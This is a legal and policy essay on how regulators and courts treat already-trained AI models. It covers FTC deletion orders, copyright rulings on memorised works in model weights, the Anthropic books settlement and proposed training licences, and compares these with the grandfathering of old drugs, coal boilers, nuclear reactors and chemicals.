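Courts have had little chance to settle the question. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not defend itself. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and gave up its right to judicial review. Many companies would rather lose a model than spend years in court, especially if they have already replaced it or can do so cheaply. A developer with a $500 million model would have a much stronger reason to fight. Hutson and Winters, who want the FTC to order deletion more often, urge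 legislators to write the remedy into law so that it is less open to challenge.

A company challenging a deletion order would probably do better to argue that the FTC lacked authority than that the order was retroactive. The companies' conduct was already illegal, and a deletion order bars future use of the model without making them pay for past use. But the FTC was using an old statute in a new way, which leaves room to argue that the statute never authorized such orders.

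Kaminski suggests that some commissioners may have promoted deletion to replace the financial remedies the FTC lost in the 2021 *AMG* ruling. That could help explain why the agency ordered deletion more often afterwards, but not why it started, since the first order came in 2019 and the FTC proposed the Everalbum settlement three months before the ruling.

### A frontier model with a little unlawful data

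Suppose a developer runs a note-taking app and promises users that it will not train on their notes. It then includes 1.5 billion tokens of the notes in the 15 trillion it uses to train a frontier model, at a cost of $500 million. The notes make up 0.01% of the training data. If every token contributed equally, their share of the training cost would be

$500,000,000 × 0.0001 = $50,000.

Under the Everalbum definition, the developer would have to destroy the whole model, because it was built "in part" with the notes. The order would cost 10,000 times the notes' share. Meeting the 90-day deadline without interrupting the service would also be very hard, since a frontier training run can take months.

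Wilf-Townsend calls this approach a "no bad bytes" rule. He argues that the logic of disgorgement doesn't support deleting large language models trained on immense datasets, because too little of their value comes from the unlawfully obtained data. In Everalbum's case, by contrast, users' photos were a major ingredient of a single-purpose model, although the FTC did not have to show how much the photos had improved it.

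But a token count is a poor measure of value. A model might learn things from private notes that it would not learn from public web pages, or the notes might add nothing. The developer could estimate the difference by training small models with and without the notes, but the results might not hold for a large one. The calculation also covers only one source at a time. If a developer unlawfully took data from 5,000 apps, and each supplied 0.01% of the training data, it could argue that removing any one app's data would barely change the model, even though the apps together supplied half of the training data.

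Under Wilf-Townsend's test, courts would first assess how much of a model's value comes from unlawful data. He would not rule out deletion even where that data added little value. He would have courts consider how blameworthy the developer was, the hardship on each side, and whether fine-tuning, unlearning or filtering could solve the problem. Kaminski objects to the first step. One advantage of deletion is that nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation, but this step would require courts to put a price on the data instead.

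On these criteria, the answer for the note-taking company might depend on what the model does with the notes. If it repeats people's private notes to strangers and filters can't reliably prevent this, the case for withdrawing the model is strong, even if the notes were a small share of its training data. If it never repeats them, a court could order the developer to delete the notes, keep them out of future models and retire the current model once a replacement is ready. Customers would avoid a sudden loss of service, but the developer would keep nearly everything it gained.

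Depending on its wording, a deletion order may also cover models trained on the outputs of the deleted model. Developers often train new models this way, as Google did with Gemma 3. If the note-taking company used its frontier model to train a smaller one, the smaller model might never have processed any of the notes. The Everalbum definition covers models developed "using" the users' data, so the company could argue that the smaller model is exempt. The Cambridge Analytica order is broader, since it covers any work product that "originated" even partly from the data. Read literally, it could include every later model in the same family.

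### Deletion as a deterrent

The main argument for deleting the whole model is that a milder order might not deter anyone. Chopra explains that the FTC could not fine Everalbum for a first offence because the agency had not written a formal rule against the practice. The note-taking company would be in the same position. Without deletion, it might only have to promise not to mislead users again, as OkCupid did. It would have gained a slightly better model and paid no fine for breaking its original promise.

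Even when the FTC can fine a large company, the fine may have little effect. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former FTC adviser, told CyberScoop that "the data and the models are where the money is". Hutson and Winters argue that the risk of losing a model gives companies a strong reason to check where their data comes from. Winters said in the same article that a company with poor records may have to delete more because it can't show which models used the unlawful data.

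The American approach favors developers with good records, but it is harsh on a developer that trained a model before anyone expected it to track every source. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told CyberScoop that AI systems "are not designed to be rolled back to certain points in time". The European Commission's guidelines on old general-purpose models take nearly the opposite approach, since missing information can excuse a developer from retraining.

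A severe penalty can also have perverse effects. Hutson and Winters accept that deletion is blunt and could effectively close some companies, and that an out-of-date privacy policy might be enough to put a model at risk. If a developer can lose its whole model over the smallest lapse, it has little reason to report a mistake. Regulators might also hesitate to threaten a remedy they consider excessive, and the remedy would then deter few of the largest developers. A fine based on turnover would be easier to match to the offence, but the FTC would need a new rule or statute to impose one for most first offences.

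### Whether deletion fits the harm

Lee argues that the FTC has treated two remedies, data-based deletion and use-based deletion, as one. Data-based deletion takes away what a company gained by obtaining data illegally. Use-based deletion removes a model that harms people, even one built lawfully, and resembles the recall of a dangerous product. A regulator needs to show a connection between the unlawful data and the model to seek the first, and evidence of the harm to seek the second.

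Either remedy can burden the wrong company. In the OkCupid case, OkCupid broke its promise to users, but deletion affected only Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of anything. Yet if Clarifai had kept its models, it would have continued to benefit from photos that their owners had never agreed to share. A payment from OkCupid to its users would have suited the broken promise better, but only deletion could completely stop further use of the photos.

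Deleting a frontier model would harm many more people. Thousands of businesses may have built products on it with no way to know what was in the training data. If a data broker had lied to the developer about where some of the data came from, an order to delete the model would punish the developer and its customers, while the broker would keep its fee.

Lee accepts that deletion may be justified when the offence is egregious or the possible harm is great. But she prefers a range of remedies like those for ordinary products, where regulators and manufacturers can start with warnings and repairs before they stop sales and offer refunds. For a model that leaks private notes, a repair might be a filter or further training, and the regulator could order withdrawal if tests showed that the leaks continued.

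## Copyright claims over models already trained

When a copyright owner sues over an already trained model, much depends on whether the weights contain a copy of the work. Training involves copying, because the developer downloads the work, cleans it and converts it into tokens. If the weights contain no copy, any infringement ended with the training, and the owner can claim damages for it but has little legal control over the model. If they do contain one, the developer copies the work again whenever it loads the model onto another server, and the infringement may continue for as long as the developer offers the model.

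Whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work also affects when and where the owner can sue. American law generally gives copyright owners three years to bring a claim, so a claim over training in 2022 may have expired. A developer that trained abroad may have done nothing that a local court can punish. But a copy inside the weights would exist in every country where someone hosts or downloads the model. With an open-weight model such as Mistral Small 3.1, hosts such as Google Cloud and everyone who downloaded the file would also be copying the work.

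Courts in three countries have reached different answers:

| Case | Does the model contain a copy? | Is that copy unlawful? | Order about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (San Francisco, June 2025) | The judge assumed so | No, training was fair use | None |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (London, November 2025) | No | Did not arise | None |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Munich, November 2025) | Yes, of song lyrics | Yes | Stop copying the lyrics in models |
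| *GEMA v. Suno* (Munich, July 2026) | Yes, of songs | Yes | Stop offering the model in Germany |

### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) records in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) that the lyrics were in OpenAI's training data. When GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics without letting it search the web, the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models returned altered versions.

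OpenAI argued that its models contain no identifiable record of any song. It said that training on the lyrics had helped adjust the models' parameters, but that a particular sequence of words becomes probable only once a user enters a prompt. It also called nearly all of the models' answers hallucinations because they differed from the real lyrics.

The court disagreed, in four steps:

1. Comparing the original lyrics with the answers to simple prompts is enough to show that a model has memorised them.
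2. Memorised lyrics are a reproduction under German copyright law, because the model holds them in physical form and people can perceive them indirectly, by prompting it.
3. The owner need not point to a separate record in the model. It is enough that the work, broken up into parameters, is in there.
4. The exception for text and data mining, which allows automated analysis of works unless the owner has reserved its rights, covers copying to prepare the training data. It doesn't cover the copies that training leaves in the model.

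*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found copying both in the model and in its answers to users. GEMA lost only on its claims about the songwriters' personality rights. The ruling resembles the EDPB's position on personal data, which also depends on what someone can extract from the weights.

OpenAI asked for at least six months to adapt if it lost, and for the right to pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction. The court's order includes neither. German law allows payment in place of an injunction only if the infringer was not at fault, and the court held OpenAI liable for damages, which requires fault. Each breach of the order can bring a fine of up to €250,000. OpenAI must also disclose the relevant revenue since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

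Complying with the order is technically difficult because an output filter could stop ChatGPT from printing the lyrics, but the order also forbids copying them in the models themselves. OpenAI could try unlearning, retrain the models without the songs, or move the models out of Germany, since Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* describes the ban as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI had warned that an injunction of uncertain scope might force it to close its German service over what it considered a trivial part of what ChatGPT does. The problem was already smaller for GPT-4, which OpenAI had withdrawn from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, six months before the judgment.

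OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. The case was still open in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

### Getty's photographs and Stable Diffusion

A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London ruled in favour of Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and against Getty Images, which licenses photographs. Getty had started with much broader claims. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that Getty dropped its claim over training because it lacked a link to the UK, and its claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

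That left a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns importing or dealing in an infringing copy. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) summarises Getty's argument that making the weights in the UK would have infringed its copyright, and that Stability therefore could not lawfully import them. If the court had accepted this argument, developers could not have avoided British copyright law by training abroad.

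The judge accepted that an infringing "article" under the statute can be intangible, so a downloaded file can qualify. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained or stored Getty's pictures: "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). The weights had changed in response to the pictures during training, but she did not consider that enough to make the model an infringing copy.

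Getty took its claim over the imported weights to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* cautions that even a win would not establish whether a developer may train on copyrighted pictures in Britain, because Getty abandoned its training claim before judgment.

### How much a model can memorise

The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence before them. In Munich, GEMA showed that the model could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs in recognisable form. In London, Getty's case rested on its pictures' influence on the model's weights, and the judge found on the evidence that the weights stored no copies.

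Both findings are technically plausible. A language model is far too small to hold all its training data. The 24 billion parameters of Mistral Small 3.1 take up 48 gigabytes at two bytes each. If Mistral trained it on 14 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes of text each, the text came to about 56 terabytes, more than 1,000 times as much, and no ordinary compression could shrink it that far. But a model can memorise a passage that appears many times in its training data, and the lyrics of a hit song appear on many websites.

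Owners may have to prove memorisation one work at a time. This would favour owners of famous works over owners of obscure ones, although the developer copied both in the same way. An owner who can't get the text out of the model would have a claim only over the training.

Legal disagreement remains over what counts as storage. The Munich court found that the model stored the lyrics even though they were spread across parameters that also serve other purposes. A British court could accept the same evidence of memorisation and still require something closer to a stored file, though that requirement would be hard to justify if the model reproduces the work on request.

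### The Suno judgment

The same Munich court extended its reasoning in a case against Suno, an American company whose models generate music. The order in LG München I (2026) covers five musical works and the chorus of a sixth. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, Suno must stop storing the works in its model and stop offering that model in Germany.

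Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that the German court in GEMA's case against Suno treated offering the model and the app as an infringement in itself. A company repeats that act every day it offers a model, so the model's age doesn't protect the company. The court also applied American law to the training done in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defence.

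GEMA had entered some prompts more than 100 times to get the results it used in court. Suno could fairly ask whether a song that appears once in 100 attempts is stored in the model or produced by chance. The judges still held Suno responsible, because the prompts gave only the lyrics and a musical style, and the melody came from the model.

Suno argued that publishing the training summary the AI Act requires would satisfy all its copyright obligations. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court rejected this argument. The court also did not think that the Act's duty to have a copyright policy widened the exception for text and data mining. A provider that has until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act can therefore lose a copyright case over the same model much earlier.

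The EU's Court of Justice may settle some of these questions in a case about Google's Gemini. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion doesn't bind the judges. Holding Google liable for responses would also leave open whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it was trained on, and developers can filter out infringing responses.

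### Fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In the United States, a model can contain copies and still be lawful, because fair use excuses some copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books from three online collections, Books3, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept all of this in a central library and selected books from there for training. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup considered each use separately:

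- Training models on the books was fair use, which he called "exceedingly transformative".
- Scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for and then discarded.
- Keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use, whatever Anthropic later did with them.

The authors suing Anthropic said that each trained model retained compressed copies of their books and could have recited them almost word for word. Judge Alsup assumed this was true and still found the training lawful. Nobody accused Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, of giving infringing text to users, which helped Anthropic's case. Other software filtered the model's inputs and outputs. Alsup also accepted that copying whole books was reasonably necessary for training, even though Anthropic needed no particular book, according to the US Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz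 v. Anthropic PBC*.

Alsup is a trial judge, so other courts need not follow his ruling. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, complains in *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* that he decided the fair use question before the authors had gathered full evidence, especially about harm to the value of their books. The ruling may also be less useful to a developer whose chatbot reproduces books. In the Suno case, the Munich judges considered American fair use for a model whose outputs reproduced the songs, and they reached the opposite conclusion.

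### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. A jury could have awarded as little as $200 per book if the infringement was innocent, or as much as $150,000 if it was wilful. For the 482,460 books eventually covered by the case, damages would have come to about $362 million at the usual minimum of $750 per book and about $72 billion at the maximum. Anthropic had complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle and feared a bill of more than $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*. That is roughly the maximum award for each of the seven million pirated copies.

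Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or

$1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,460 ≈ $3,109

for each book before costs. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the deal on 20 July 2026 and cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they wanted to about $101.5 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites an author's calculation that this leaves $3,127 for each of the 440,490 books that someone had claimed by April. Publishers will often take half. Two groups of lawyers have since appealed over fees, and in late August a class member filed a notice of appeal against the settlement itself, which could delay payment.

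#### What Anthropic has to destroy

Under a class action settlement, Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, along with copies made from them, except where the law requires it to preserve them. It does not have to destroy or retrain any model. One objector asked for the models to be destroyed too, but the judge replied that such requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

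The court also noted Anthropic's statement that no part of the two collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found in 2025 that Anthropic trained various models on parts of its pirated collections, including these two. The statement and the finding are consistent if Anthropic never released those models commercially. Neither the statement nor the settlement covers Books3, the third collection.

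#### Claims the authors keep

The authors gave up claims about Anthropic's past downloading and copying of the listed books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) explains that they kept all claims about outputs and about anything Anthropic does on or after 25 August 2025. The settlement does not affect claims about books outside the list.

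For a model trained before that date, the value of the limit again depends on whether the weights contain a copy of the work. If they contain a copy of a novel, Anthropic may still be copying it, and the novelist never agreed to that. She would still have to persuade a court to reject Alsup's view of fair use. If the weights contain no copy, she has little left to sue over except infringing outputs or new training.

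Owners of 1,802 books opted out of the settlement by the deadline and kept all their claims, including the old ones. Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since filed their own lawsuits.

The $1.5 billion payment may deter piracy more than it deters unlicensed training. It is the largest known copyright recovery, but only about 15% of what Anthropic spent on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Under Alsup's ruling, a competitor can also avoid the same liability by buying and scanning one second-hand copy of each book, which pays the author nothing.

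### The American power to destroy infringing copies

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act allows a court to impound suspected infringing copies during a lawsuit. In its final judgment, the court may order "the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies made or used in violation of copyright. The power extends to plates, moulds, master tapes and other articles that can be used to reproduce them.

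A copyright owner could argue that this section covers a model because its weights are an infringing copy, as the Munich court held under German law. The owner could also argue that the weights are equivalent to a printing plate, because someone can use them to produce copies. That comparison is imperfect because a plate for a pirated novel has no lawful use, while a language model that can recite the novel can also write software and translate letters.

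When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction under section 503 of all GPT and other language models, and all training sets, that incorporated its work. As of December 2026, no American court appears to have ordered the destruction of a large language model under that section. The destruction in *Bartz* covered only the book files.

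Such an order faces several obstacles. If training is fair use, the model isn't the product of a violation and section 503 doesn't apply. A model that learned from a book but can't reproduce it is also hard to describe as either a copy or a plate, whereas the FTC's deletion orders weren't limited to copies and plates. Finally, under section 503 a court "may" order destruction but doesn't have to. A judge who found that GPT-4o had memorised 50 articles could instead require a filter or further training, or only award damages.

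A copyright owner who wants payment may not need to obtain the order. A 2% chance of losing a $500 million model is an expected loss of $10 million before counting lost sales, so a developer might pay a good deal to avoid that risk. Critics could call this extortion if the work contributed almost nothing to the model. Owners can answer that the developer could have asked for a licence first. Judge Alsup found that Anthropic wrote to major publishers about licences in 2024 and then let the conversations lapse.

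### Charging for past training

Payment is attractive when a model already exists, because it compensates authors without taking the model away from its users. Rightholders argue that the developer is still earning money from their work. GEMA wants both training and reproduction to require a licence, and its *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the Suno judgment as confirmation that AI companies must pay creators appropriately.

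Developers answer that they owe nothing for most training. OpenAI told the Munich court that analysing a text during training is like reading or enjoying it, which copyright law has never controlled. It also pointed out that GEMA exists to sell licences and has to offer them on reasonable terms. OpenAI argued that GEMA had no real interest in stopping the models and was using the threat of an injunction to impose its own licensing scheme. This argument fits poorly with OpenAI's position that it shouldn't need a licence, but it suggests that money would satisfy some claimants.

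An Indian government committee proposed a mandatory licence in a working paper in December 2025. Developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access, and copyright owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body that would distribute it. The committee intended the charge to apply also to companies that had already trained their models. In a non-binding resolution of March 2026, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine whether payment could cover past uses, but it opposed a general licence in exchange for a flat fee.

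A share of revenue would charge developers according to what their models earn, rather than for each book used, as the *Bartz* settlement did. At a rate of 1%, a developer whose old model earned $50 million in its last year would owe $500,000 for that year and nothing once it retired the model. At $3,000 a book, a developer that had used 100,000 books would owe $300 million, whether or not the model ever made money. The revenue charge also suits developers with poor records, because it can be calculated without a list of works. Without that list, though, whoever distributes the money would need another way to divide it, and would probably end up favouring well-known authors or those who register.

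A mandatory licence would take away an author's power to refuse, which some authors value more than a small royalty. It would also charge developers for training that a court might have found lawful. But both sides would avoid years of litigation, and small developers would get the same access to books as companies that can afford to buy and scan millions of them.

The charge would be easiest to defend if it applied only to revenue earned after the law took effect. A developer could then avoid it by withdrawing the old model, so it would work like other continuing duties. A backdated charge is harder to defend, particularly in the EU. Since 2021, EU countries have had to allow text and data mining for commercial purposes unless the rights holder opts out. If an author didn't opt out, the developer may have copied her book lawfully, and a retroactive charge for that copying would have to meet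 the strict conditions in *Racke*. If she did opt out and the developer copied the book anyway, she can already claim damages under existing law.

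## How drug, power-plant, nuclear and chemical rules treated what already existed

Long before it regulated AI, the United States had to decide how to treat products and plants older than its rules. It reviewed old drugs one by one, exempted old power plants until their owners modified them, and made regulators justify the cost of most new requirements for old nuclear reactors. It left tens of thousands of old chemicals on the market without reviewing them. The oldest of these choices dates from 1962, so their results are much easier to see than those of the AI Act.

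### Old drugs without proof that they worked

From 1938, American manufacturers had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. In 1962 Congress required them to show effectiveness too. It also told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to apply the new standard to drugs the agency had approved since 1938.

According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess more than 3,400 drugs, then checked the academy's reports and published its own findings. If a drug worked for at least one use on its label, the manufacturer could keep selling it for that use, but needed an approved application that covered effectiveness. If the evidence fell short, the manufacturer could request a hearing. The FDA withdrew the drug's approval if nobody requested a hearing or if the agency denied the request.

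*A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reproduces figures the FDA gave Congress. By 1984 the agency had found about 2,225 of the roughly 3,400 drugs under review, or 65%, effective for at least one use. The other 1,175 or so had failed or were still waiting for a decision. The FDA estimated that each drug in the review had five close imitations on the market, so its findings affected about 17,000 more products.

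The last cases have taken decades longer. The FDA issued a final decision on a group of hormone tablets in May 2026, 64 years after the law changed. Five proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines for obesity, and the agency lets manufacturers keep selling the drugs until it decides. In February 2016, just under 250 listed products contained ingredients under review in the proceedings then open, and about 200 of them had no FDA approval.

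A manufacturer with a weak drug had reason to request a hearing, because it could keep selling the drug while it waited. Congress could have reversed that incentive by requiring unproven drugs to leave the market on a fixed date. But patients would have lost access to drugs whenever the FDA fell behind, and most of the drugs turned out to be effective for at least one use. A deadline that manufacturers could extend only by submitting new evidence might have avoided both problems.

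Researchers could at least obtain the missing evidence by running new trials, because an old drug is still the same compound. Testers can likewise run new safety tests on an old model's weights.

### Coal plants that were exempt until modified

The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired boilers. Amendments in 1977 tightened the limits so much that new boilers in effect needed scrubbers, which remove the gas from the exhaust. Existing boilers were exempt from these federal standards until their owners modified them, although states could set their own limits.

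The exemption saved owners of old boilers the cost of a scrubber. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run. Legislators nevertheless expected the exemption to stop mattering as old boilers closed, because they thought a boiler lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

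Boilers might have lasted that long anyway, so researchers have tried to isolate the effect of the exemption. In the published version of the same study, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler*, found that it cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. Those two figures imply a yearly chance of about 4% without the exemption and 1.6% with it. If the rates stayed constant, the share of boilers still running after ten years would be

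0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66% without the exemption, and 0.984¹⁰ ≈ 85% with it.

Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days of continuous operation. The extra sulphur dioxide did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year, by the study's rough estimate. In the 2022 draft, the effect was smaller where states had their own strict limits, which suggests that an exemption does less harm when other laws still apply to the old plant.

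Economists would expect this, because strict rules for new plants make them more expensive to build, so owners keep old ones running. Grist's *Moving Beyond Vintage-Differentiated Regulation* argues that pollution can end up higher than it would have been without the new rule. That isn't inevitable, since the same rules may also lead utilities to build gas plants instead of new coal plants.

#### The dispute over routine maintenance

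The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not count "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement" at a power plant as a modification, so an owner could try to rebuild an old plant one part at a time and call each job routine.

In *Wisconsin Electric Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990), a utility planned to replace large components at a plant whose units dated from 1935 to 1950, so that the units could run well past their planned retirement. A federal appeals court agreed with the EPA that the work was not routine. The agency considered the work's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost, which gave owners little certainty in advance about whether a project would count as routine. From 1999 the government sued several utilities over projects they had carried out years earlier.

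In 2003 the EPA issued a rule that let owners replace parts with equivalent ones and keep the exemption if the work cost no more than 20% of the price of replacing the whole unit. A court struck down the rule in 2006 because the Clean Air Act applies to "any physical change" that increases emissions.

A strict test can also discourage useful repairs. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a study of coal plants, found some evidence that owners spent less on old plants when they risked losing the exemption. Under the AI Act, the vendor of an exempt hiring tool may face the same choice between repairing the tool and protecting its exemption.

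### Nuclear reactors and the backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can require changes, which the industry calls backfits, to a reactor it has already licensed. Under a 1970 rule, the regulator could order a backfit if it provided "substantial, additional protection". GAO's *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), an audit for Congress, found that regulators had formally used the rule only once, in 1973, at the Indian Point 1 plant near New York. The owner closed the plant rather than pay for the changes.

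In practice regulators made many more demands informally. NRC staff would raise a new concern while reviewing a licence or before letting a plant restart after refuelling, and the utility usually complied because a delay would have cost more. By 1982 utilities had spent an average of about $55 million per plant on backfits at older reactors. Some backfits made the plants safer, but the NRC rarely checked beforehand whether they would. One new requirement for testing emergency diesel generators made them less reliable.

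In 1985 the NRC adopted a stricter rule, which it had to amend after losing in court. The current text, in eCFR's *Backfitting*, sets two conditions for most backfits:

- the change must substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security;
- that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs.

The NRC has to document its analysis, including the effect on accident risk, the cost of shutting the plant down during the work, and whether the plant's age makes the change less practical.

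Suppose a new cooling system would halve a reactor's yearly chance of a severe accident from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000, and an accident would do $50 billion of damage. Ignoring interest, the benefit is

$50 billion × (1/20,000 − 1/40,000) = $1.25 million a year.

A system that costs $10 million is worth installing if the reactor has 20 years left, because the total benefit is $25 million, but not if it has four years left, because the benefit is then only $5 million. The older plant therefore keeps the higher risk, which is defensible only if that risk was tolerable to begin with.

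For that reason, the rule's cost test does not apply when a plant is breaking an existing requirement, when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or when the NRC raises the level of protection it considers adequate. The last exception came from *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule's 1985 version for letting the NRC consider cost when it defined adequate protection. The court said the NRC must secure adequate protection regardless of cost and may weigh costs only for improvements beyond it.

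#### After Fukushima

The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 led the NRC to order changes at American reactors, on several different grounds. NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* records them:

| Order | Ground |
|---|---|
| Strategies for surviving extreme natural events (2012) | Adequate protection |
| Reliable vents for reactor containments (2012) | Adequate protection |
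| Instruments to measure water in spent fuel pools (2012) | Special exemption from the backfit rule |
| Vents that work during a severe accident (2013) | Substantial safety gain that justified the cost |

For the 2013 vents, the measurable benefits alone might not have covered the cost. The NRC also counted benefits it could not quantify, such as several independent layers of defence. The cost test is therefore somewhat flexible, though much depends on how the commissioners choose to use it.

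In January 2019 the NRC's commissioners used the backfit rule to remove large parts of a permanent rule their own staff had drafted. Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019) says the staff wanted to require training, drills and preparation for newly estimated floods and earthquakes. Three of the five commissioners voted against these requirements. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2019), they found "no basis to conclude" that requiring training and drills would substantially increase safety, since guidance already covered them. Plants would deal with floods and earthquakes individually, through a separate process.

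The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) objected that about two-thirds of American nuclear plants faced flood hazards greater than they were originally designed to withstand. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the new estimate for flooding from intense local rain was more than 25 feet higher than the old one. The NRC could answer that most of its post-Fukushima improvements were in place by the end of 2016, and that it could still order changes at any plant that needed them. But a general rule would have required every owner to prepare for the new estimates, instead of leaving the NRC to decide plant by plant whether to act.

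Old reactors may keep operating for a long time, because the NRC proposed in July 2026 to let renewed licences run for up to 40 years instead of 20, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

### The 62,000 chemicals nobody had to review

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before they made a new chemical. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce, according to Denison's primer on the law. The EPA could regulate these too, but it had no duty to review them, and companies could keep selling them without a review.

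The EPA struggled to use its power over existing chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act. To make a company test an old chemical, it generally needed some evidence that the chemical might be dangerous, and without tests it often had none. In 1989 the agency banned most products containing asbestos, whose dangers were well known. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk. The agency did not appeal, and for decades it did not attempt another comprehensive ban under the Act.

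Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in June 2016. The EPA must now evaluate existing chemicals by enforceable deadlines, and it receives regular funding to do so. It decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost, which it weighs only when choosing restrictions. It no longer has to prove that it chose the least burdensome restriction. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* lists the first ten chemicals the agency chose to evaluate, including asbestos and the solvent methylene chloride.

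The work is still slow. The law requires the EPA to have at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way and normally allows three years for each. At that minimum pace, 1,000 chemicals would take 150 years. *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, from the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, welcomes the deadlines but expects progress to remain slow. Many of the 62,000 chemicals are probably harmless or no longer in use, so a good method of choosing which to examine matters more than the total.

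During the 40 years before the reform, other companies built products and factories around the exempt chemicals. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, attribute this to a common misunderstanding that exemption meant approval. By the time the EPA began its evaluations, a ban could disrupt whole supply chains. Companies could say they had relied on the chemicals, although much of that reliance had developed because nobody reviewed them.

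### Kaplow's case against relief

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow argued that governments should usually not protect existing investments from new rules. Exemptions, grace periods and compensation work like free insurance, so an investor who expects one of them has less reason to think about what the law might require later.

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer's records. Let k be the cost of recording the sources of its training data as it collects them, r the cost of reconstructing those records years later, and p the probability that a law will demand them. The developer saves money on average by keeping records now if

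k < p × r.

If keeping good records costs a developer $200,000, reconstructing them later costs $2 million, and there is a 30% chance that a law will require them, the expected cost of waiting is $600,000. The developer should therefore keep the records. But if it expects legislators to exempt old models or excuse missing records, it expects to save the $200,000 at no risk, so it doesn't keep them. When a law arrives, the developer can truthfully say that compliance would be very expensive.

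Kaplow compared legal change to changes in the market. A rival's better product can destroy the value of a company's investment, just as a new law can, and governments don't normally compensate the company for that loss. Shareholders can reduce either risk by spreading their money across many companies.

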